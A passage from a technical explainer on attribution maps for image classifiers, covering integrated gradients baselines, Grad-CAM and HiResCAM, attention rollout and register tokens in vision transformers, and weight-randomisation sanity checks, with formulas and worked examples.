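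*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) moves the pixels with the smallest slopes first, so the path depends on the model as well as the image. This left less noise outside the object in the paper's example of a flower pot. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the guided path beat the straight line on all three ImageNet networks but on only one of three networks trained to recognise cat and dog breeds.

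Blur integrated gradients start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpen it step by step. Kim and colleagues find that the resulting maps concentrate on outlines. Their own method, spectral integrated gradients, breaks the difference between baseline and image into components and adds the largest first, so that broad structure appears before detail. It had the best score in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. It took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for the straight line and about 12 for a competing method that searches for a path. The spectral method has a setting for how far the components overlap in time, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score on pet breeds from 0.521 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues state that their argument for the path does not show that the map is faithful, and that the same is true of the straight line.

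*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction in which all classes are equally likely. The algorithm starts at the original image and changes it gradually until the model's prediction is close to that baseline. This avoids having to choose a colour to represent "nothing". The method requires solving a system of equations at every step, although a faster variant avoids most of that work, and it needs extra smoothing to keep the changes from turning into speckle. The endpoint is still an image, and it differs for each photograph. The scores add up to the change in the model's output between that endpoint and the original image, and the endpoint may not have reached the intended prediction.

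*FRInGe* did best on five of six ImageNet networks in a test of whether the sizes of the attribution scores match changes in confidence as pixels are added. Blur integrated gradients did best among the established methods when only the order of the pixels counted. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that this is partly because the test removes pixels by blurring them, as the method does. The same suspicion applies to many published rankings of baselines and paths, since a map may score well because its method and the test represent missing pixels in the same way.

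Some changes to the method affect completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines taken from the straight line, and proves that this is equivalent to giving the later part of the line more weight. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output along the line. For the saturated function with evenly spread baselines, that average is 0.75, so the total falls from 1 to 0.25. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps the total but treats as a choice how each step's change in output is divided among the pixels. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the slopes, and another method uses the squared slopes.

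Sarpong and Commey ask every study to report its baseline and path, which is the minimum readers need. With little extra effort, anyone making a map can also compute it with two defensible baselines and trust only the features that appear in both.

### The constant-shift test

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) argues that a saliency map should stay the same when a change to the data has no effect on the model. The paper's test adds a constant shift $m$ to every image and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. If the original first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$. The two networks then have the same weights, and they have the same gradients and outputs for corresponding images.

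A linear model with $w = (2, -1)$ and an image at (1, 3) can illustrate how an input shift affects integrated gradients. Shifting the image by (1, 1) raises $w \cdot x$ by 1, so the bias changes from 0 to −1 to keep the output the same.

| | Original | Shifted, zero baseline | Shifted, baseline moved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Baseline | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
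| Output for the image | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output for the baseline | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scores | (2, −3) | (4, −4) | (2, −3) |
| Sum of scores | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the zero baseline, the scores change from (2, −3) to (4, −4), although the model treats the picture as before. Completeness holds in every column, so checking it does not reveal the problem.

The map changes because, after the shift, the zero baseline (0, 0) represents the picture that used to be (−1, −1). The map is still correct, but it compares the image with a different picture. Moving the baseline along with the images to (1, 1) restores (2, −3). The same is true of any network and any shift, because the differences $x_i - x'_i$ and all the slopes along the line stay the same.

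Kindermans and colleagues found this themselves for a simple case. They shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. Integrated gradients changed with a zero baseline, but not with a baseline set to the darkest value in the shifted data. They then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps from both baselines. When they used a shift built from a drawing of a cat, a map for a digit showed the cat. In those two experiments, the "black" baseline was a uniform image at the lowest value in the data, not the original black image with the shift added. Adding the checkerboard or the cat to the original baseline would have kept the map unchanged.

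The test therefore shows how easily a carelessly chosen baseline can produce a false map, not that integrated gradients are unreliable for a fixed baseline picture. Preprocessing often changes which colour zero stands for, so the safe procedure is to choose the baseline as a picture and pass it through the same preprocessing as the image.

### A theorem on complete and linear methods

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a score may not support the conclusion that people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the pixel raises the output, and that a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel is irrelevant.

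One pixel that goes from 0 to 1 is enough to see why. Compare the two models

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so by completeness both get a score of 1. But between 0.5 and 1, raising the pixel raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The score for $g$ is still positive because $g$ rises by 1.5 near the baseline and later falls by only 0.5. Models that behave the same near the image can also get different scores. The model $h(x) = \max(x, 0.5)$ matches $f$ above 0.5 but gets a score of only 0.5, because it is flat below 0.5.

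The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's score depends on its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value. The user wants to decide between two ways in which the output might respond to a pixel near its present value, such as rising or falling, and applies some rule to the map to do so. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models of the first kind, and the sensitivity its lowest chance over all models of the second kind. Then, for every possible rule,

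$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of pixel values the user is asking about, but still within the possible values. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with any piecewise linear function farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption because they can reproduce such functions exactly. One can then keep the behaviour near the image fixed and change the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value, as $g$ does.

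Training might rarely or never produce a worst case like $g$, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and for certain baseline distributions, the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the example, sometimes did much better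 on the tabular data. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result is therefore not a reason to return to gradients. It is also narrow, because the experiments considered only ten randomly sampled pixels, each as a separate feature. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but these experiments do not test whether a map can locate a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels.

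Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Gradients lie outside it, and they do reveal how the output responds to a small enough change. The theorem also leaves completeness intact: the scores of $f$ and $g$ correctly report that the output rose by 1 between the baseline and the image. Someone who wants that total divided along a stated path can still use integrated gradients. For linear models, and for others about which enough is known beforehand, the scores can support conclusions about local behaviour too. (*The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves a separate limit, on the stability of rankings when features are correlated.)

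For everyone else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly: change the feature, run the model again and record the output. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a change of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range $\delta$ after $n$ random trials is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials on one pixel are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and for a ten-pixel watermark it is already about 20,000.

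A full search is therefore infeasible for a real watermark, but users rarely need one. To learn whether the watermark affects a given prediction, they can paint over it with the surrounding background and rerun the model, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag on the horse pictures. The result may differ with another replacement.

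## Computing maps from inner layers with Grad-CAM and attention

Gradient maps and integrated gradients both trace gradients back through every layer to the pixels, which adds noise to the maps. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose that layer in *Grad-CAM* because its filters respond to features such as object parts, while its output still keeps the layout of the image, which the later fully connected layers lose.

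### Grad-CAM step by step

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. To compute a Grad-CAM map for class $c$:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the slope of the logit $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
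3. Average the slopes within each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, interpolating between the cells.

With $Z$ cells in each feature map, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

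Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately. But the step also removes evidence against the class, as guided backpropagation does.

Grad-CAM separates classes much better than most pixel-level maps. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, while guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both. With one guess per ImageNet photograph, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong 56.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from gradient maps of the same network.

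### What the grid can resolve

The network in that test, VGG-16, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. A small watermark may fill only one cell. The smooth blob around it on the finished map comes from the interpolation and gives no information about the model.

The grid is therefore fine enough to separate a cat from the dog beside it, but too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears led to "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. The result showed stripes, but they came from guided backpropagation, so they hardly reflect what the network learned.

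Each cell also depends on far more of the image than the square it covers. In VGG-16, the filter and pooling sizes let a cell in the last convolutional layer respond to a region 196 pixels wide, most of the photograph. Pixels near the centre of that region usually affect the cell most, but a bright cell doesn't prove that the evidence is in the square it covers. Earlier layers have smaller regions and often a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in residual networks (ResNets), maps from earlier layers separate the classes much less well.

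### How averaging misleads

Step 3 can put the evidence in the wrong cell. Suppose the last layer has a single feature map with four cells, and the logit is four times the upper left cell. For one image, the feature map and its slopes are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average slope is 1, so Grad-CAM returns $A$ and marks both upper cells equally. But changing the upper right cell does not change the logit. If the slope there were −4 instead of 0, the average would be 0 and the map would be blank, even though both cells would affect the logit.

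Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging and multiply cell by cell:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the example, HiResCAM gives the upper left cell a score of 4 and the others zero. HiResCAM is gradient times input with the feature maps in place of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the logit is a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant, and each cell's score is exactly its term in that sum. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so this exactness is not guaranteed and saturation can hide evidence again. Even when the scores are exact, they apply to cells, and each cell may depend on a wide region of pixels.

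Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for networks that average each feature map before the final layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. In these networks every cell of a feature map has the same slope, so step 3 loses no information. The fault appears in networks without that averaging step. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a VGG-type network that could not use the bottom of the image. Grad-CAM marked the bottom anyway, but HiResCAM did not.

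Draelos and Carin also measured how far each map lay from the locations the model had used. They defined those locations by the HiResCAM formula, so HiResCAM's perfect score of zero is not evidence in its favor. In a more informative survey, they showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, and for 18 of the 20 classes the workers more often picked Grad-CAM's map as the one more focused on the named object. In networks of this kind, Grad-CAM's averaging had made the maps less faithful but more plausible. In chest CT scans, it made them less plausible. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

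### Attention maps in vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) describes them and the maps people use for them. A common version cuts a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the final layer computes the logits from this token.

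The tokens exchange information by attention. Token $i$ has a query $q_i$, which the layer compares with the key $k_j$ of every token. The results decide how much of each token's value $v_j$ token $i$ takes in:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The weights $a_{ij}$ for one token add up to 1. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads. A skip connection then adds the result to the token's previous representation, and a small network processes each token separately.

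The simplest map, last-layer attention, takes the class token's attention weights on the patches in the last layer, averages them over the heads and arranges them in a grid. These weights don't measure how much each patch affects the output. Suppose the class token gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the first patch's value raises the logit by 0.1 per unit of weight and the second's by 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5. The map would show the first patch as nine times as important, although the second contributed more than five times as much to the logit. A patch that lowers the logit can also have a large weight. Attention in earlier layers has also mixed information from other patches into each token.

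Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for text. If $W^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, rollout computes

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, and the map is the class token's row of $R$. Suppose that in a two-layer network, patch A puts all its attention on patch B in the first layer, and the class token puts all its attention on patch A in the second. Every other token in each layer attends only to itself. Last-layer attention scores patch A at 1 and patch B at 0, while rollout scores each patch at 1/4 and the class token at 1/2.

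Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. In a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where they used gradients as the reference, rollout raised the correlation much less, from 0.09 to 0.13.

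Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks between attention steps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) favours rollout as a close readout of how a transformer routes information, which is a fair defence if the user wants to know about routing. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is stricter and uses words such as "influence" only for what passes through the rollout formula, not for what happens in the network's representations.

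Neither map uses the logits. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the attention map offered as an explanation of "cat" is identical to the one for "dog". Gradient-weighted rollout brings the class in by multiplying each attention weight by the slope of the logit with respect to it:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial W_h^{(l)}} \odot W_h^{(l)}\Big)$$

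where $h$ runs over the $H$ heads. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the map. As *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out, the slopes take account of the later non-linear processing that rollout overlooks. They remain local, however, so saturation can shrink them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use the same scheme but replace the attention weights in the product with scores from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

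| Map | Computed from | Depends on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Attention weights of one layer | No |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | No |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Attention weights and slopes | Yes |
| Chefer and colleagues' map | Relevance scores and slopes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM on a transformer | Patch representations and slopes | Yes |

Grad-CAM works on transformers because the patches form a grid, but the choice of layer matters. If the logits depend only on the class token, the patch representations after the last attention step can't affect the logits. Their gradients are zero and the map is blank, so the user has to take the patch representations from before that step.

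### Spots on the map and register tokens

Attention maps of large vision transformers often show a few intense spots on empty sky or a plain wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to patches whose representations have unusually large norms. They studied DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels, and measured the norm of each patch's representation, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of patches had norms above 150. These patches looked much like their neighbours, so the model could discard their content and lose little information.

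Darcet and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a representation. A probe could tell a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8% of the time from a large-norm one. Probes that had to name the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single patch were right 17.1% of the time with ordinary patches and 79.1% with large-norm ones. The token for a large-norm patch of sky thus holds little information about the sky and a lot about the whole image. The class token does draw on that token, so the attention weight is correct, but the spot doesn't show that the model found evidence in the sky.

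Training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, removed the large norms from the patches. Registers belong to no patch, and the network discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and accuracy on ImageNet did not fall.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, but it can be avoided. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer create the large norms in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They added a blank token to the finished model and moved the activity of such neurons onto it. The patches lost their large norms and accuracy stayed the same. Silencing the neurons instead cut accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs their activity. Some models may need more than one pass. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*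 (2026) reports a more severe problem in SigLIP2, another image-and-text model, and repeats the procedure when a second set of outliers appears.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of the original findings on the largest DINOv2 model, but not the simple link between spots and norms. In a smaller DINOv2 model, the attention map had bright spots where the norms were ordinary. Large norms also occurred in small models of other families. In transformers that merge patches from layer to layer, the large-norm patches held different information, and in one of these models a probe could read the position of every such patch. A user who finds spots on a map should therefore examine the norms in that particular model before attributing the spots to large norms.

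The same caution applies to Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), who associate large-norm patches with texture and background, and registers with the meaning of the scene, in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They took the top 2.37% of patches by norm in the small DINOv2 model, which has no true outliers according to Baxevanakis and colleagues. Removing the five most active features from the registers lowered the similarity to the original representation by 48%, but removing the five least active lowered it by 47%, so the drop is weak evidence of what those features mean.

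Registers can also make a map cleaner without making it faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, took DINOv2 models with registers and restricted the class token's last attention step to either the patches or the registers. They compared each restricted output with the normal one using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two representations arrange the same images. The patches alone reproduced the normal arrangement almost perfectly in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones, and in the largest the registers alone came closer than the patches. For one photograph with a clean, convincing attention map, the part of the output that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the whole output, so the two pointed in unrelated directions.

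The information in the registers must have come from patches in earlier layers, but a last-layer map can't show which ones. Removing the registers wouldn't solve this problem either. Lappe and Giese found that in the largest DINOv2 model without registers, the skip connection carries a nearly finished class token to the last layer, where the patches add only small corrections. Anyone who publishes an attention map from a large model should at least report how much of the class token's attention goes to the registers, because that share varied widely between images in the largest model.

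## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

The formulas for these maps also work on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues can compare the trained model's map with that of a randomised copy, for the same image and class. If the two maps are nearly alike, the map can't show what the model learned, because an untrained network would produce almost the same one.

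### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues usually start by replacing the weights of the layer that computes the logits with random numbers and recording the map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. To see which layers the map depends on, they also randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained. In a separate test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them. This network can only memorise the labels, because nothing in an image predicts its label any more.

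"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. For the label test, it used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of garments). With shuffled labels, these networks still reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

Four scores measure how similar two maps are:

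| Score | Two maps are similar if |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with sign | their pixels come in the same order, from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | their pixels come in the same order of size, whatever the sign |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | their small patches have similar averages and spreads, and rise and fall together |
| Correlation of gradient histograms | their edges run in the same directions in each block |

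When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with maps of random numbers, each of the four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero over 50 images. A score near zero therefore means two maps are unrelated.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights.

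Part of this result came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug had kept the guided maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. In the paper's own runs, the maps do change at that point. The main finding stands, because randomising VGG-16's last layer, which produces the class scores, still left the guided map the same.

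### When the image is part of the map

Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. The maps still looked like the image even after randomization reached the lowest layer, and the scores that ignore sign stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero. This happens because the method multiplies the integral by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the model.

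Suppose a white digit fills a share $p$ of a black picture, and someone multiplies the picture by two unrelated sets of random slopes. The black pixels score zero in both products. Ranked by absolute value, they tie for last place in both maps, and every digit pixel ranks above them. The order within the digit is random, but the rank correlation is still

$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}$$

For a digit that fills a fifth of the picture, the correlation between the two maps' absolute values is 0.98, although the maps share only the picture. With the signs kept, the correlation is zero on average, because a digit pixel is as likely to have opposite signs in the two maps as the same sign. If all pixels are equally bright and none are black, the correlation between the absolute values is also zero. The effect is therefore strongest for sparse images such as MNIST digits.

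Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the factor's effect by leaving it out. On an Inception network with randomised weights, this roughly halved the SSIM with the original map, and the maps looked random from the third layer of randomisation onwards. The signed rank correlation was near zero with or without the factor once the last layer was randomised. In the label test on MNIST, integrated gradients still showed the digit, while the version without the factor looked like noise. They advise users to compare both versions.

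Integrated gradients pass or fail the test depending on whether the scores keep their signs or are converted to absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly made this point in a 2018 reply to Adebayo and colleagues. It is a good defence of the method but a weaker defence of the heatmaps people usually see, which show absolute values. The failed test indicates that these heatmaps mostly show the image. It makes sense to test a map in the form people will see.

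### Why guided backpropagation hardly depends on the weights

Guided backpropagation has no such factor, so something else must explain its failure. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters.

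The argument needs only one patch of the image, $y$. Let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be random filters whose weights have standard deviation $c$, and let $V_i$ be the random weight that connects filter $i$ to the logit. Guided backpropagation drops the filters whose gates are shut and those with negative $V_i$. For a large $N$ this gives

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\, \max(0, V_i)\, w_i \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\max(0, V)]\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\; \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

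A gate is open only if its filter resembles the patch $y$ at least slightly, so every filter left in the sum has a positive component along $y$. The filters' other components point in random directions and cancel out, leaving a copy of the patch. The weights to the logit affect only its overall brightness. The ordinary gradient has $V_i$ in place of $\max(0, V_i)$, so positive and negative terms cancel and the map is noise, as it should be for a random network.

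The copy is sharp because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat. A random network in which every unit is connected to the whole image did worse with 70,000 units than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though its input image was smaller.

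Training affects the map, but only through the convolutional layers. Filters in the first layer of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so flat patches disappear from the map and an outline remains. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the layers above random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more background disappeared from the guided map. Once they reached the last group of convolutional layers, using trained rather than random weights in the dense layers above made almost no difference.

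They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map stayed almost the same. It still accurately showed the panda in the image, which does little to explain why the network classified it as a busby.

Sixt and colleagues proved that some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail for a different reason. These versions pass only positive relevance down the network, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector.

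A network with two units per layer is enough to show this. Suppose all the relevance for "cat" starts in the left unit and all the relevance for "dog" starts in the right one. Suppose also that each layer passes two thirds of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other unit in that lower layer.

| Layers passed | "Cat" relevance | "Dog" relevance | Cosine similarity |
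|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |

After three layers the two maps are almost identical. In VGG-16, the positive rule also gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. Structural similarity (SSIM) was very close to 1 for the methods that fail in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The only method with modified backpropagation rules to pass was DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017), which lets positive and negative contributions mix during the backward pass.

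A popular remedy is to use the basic rule in the dense layers and the positive rule only in the convolutional ones. The map for VGG-16 then changes when the weights are randomized, so it seems to pass the test. But Sixt and colleagues found that the dense layers could only brighten or dim broad regions of the map and did not affect the fine detail within them. Such a map may be good enough for finding the dog in a photograph, but not for learning whether the ears or the fur mattered.

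Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) combine the two explanations in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Guided backpropagation and the positive rules all remove terms that would pull the result away from the layer's input, so the result turns towards that input at every layer, even when the weights are random. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information that the model uses and are not scores for individual pixels. This interpretation is reasonable if "uses" means that the convolutional layers let the information through, but it leaves open whether the information counted for or against the class.

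The outcome also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three object-detection networks. One of them, EfficientDet-D0, contains no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two are identical in this network, and guided backpropagation passed the test. Its failure on VGG-16 therefore doesn't apply to every architecture, though there is no reason to use it in a network without ReLUs.

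### Whether the task decides the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the usual tasks don't test saliency maps fairly. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained model marks the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often have one object in the middle.

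Yona and Greenfeld therefore let the task vary. If $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of a model trained on task $t$ and $S(x; M')$ the map of a random model, the effect of the model on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$. Adebayo and colleagues in effect considered only one natural task per dataset.

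In the new tasks, the correct label depends on a particular part of the image. One task removes the lower half of half the MNIST digits, and the model has to classify each digit as whole or cut. Another uses pairs of ImageNet photographs placed side by side. One photograph comes from five classes that determine the label, such as espresso, and the other from five that are irrelevant to it, such as baboon. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its gradient map and its guided backpropagation map both marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while the maps of a random network marked both halves. The two methods passed equally well on these tasks.

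The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. It also fits what Nie and colleagues found. Fine-tuning probably taught the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, and a guided map shows what those layers let through. The same finding suggests that the network's guided map for "banana" would also highlight the espresso, which these experiments didn't test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the randomisation test may be so easy that it can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

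### How much a faithful map should change

Adebayo and colleagues treated a larger change in the saliency map after randomisation as a better result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do poorly in the randomisation test but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the marked regions and measures how far the model's output falls. They attribute the conflict to the randomisation test's similarity scores and to the way it randomises the model.

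The scores reward noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with means $m$, variances $v$ and covariance $v_{AB}$, structural similarity is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{\epsilon_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{\epsilon_2 + 2 v_{AB}}{\epsilon_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants. With the means fixed and the covariance not negative, the score is lowest when the covariance is zero, and rank correlation behaves in the same way. A method that ignored the model and printed fresh random numbers every time would therefore come out on top. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from their graininess.

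Repeated patterns cause the opposite error. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the guided maps of Faster R-CNN, another of their object detectors, turned into a checkerboard when the weights were random. The pattern moved across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards looked alike.

The other objection is that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, then no layer above them can respond to it, whether trained or random, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank in both cases. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives one group of strong inputs and one group of weak ones, and each strong input is at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the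 weak group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(K \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in each group. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, the chance is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred weak inputs for every strong one, so the protection is far from complete.

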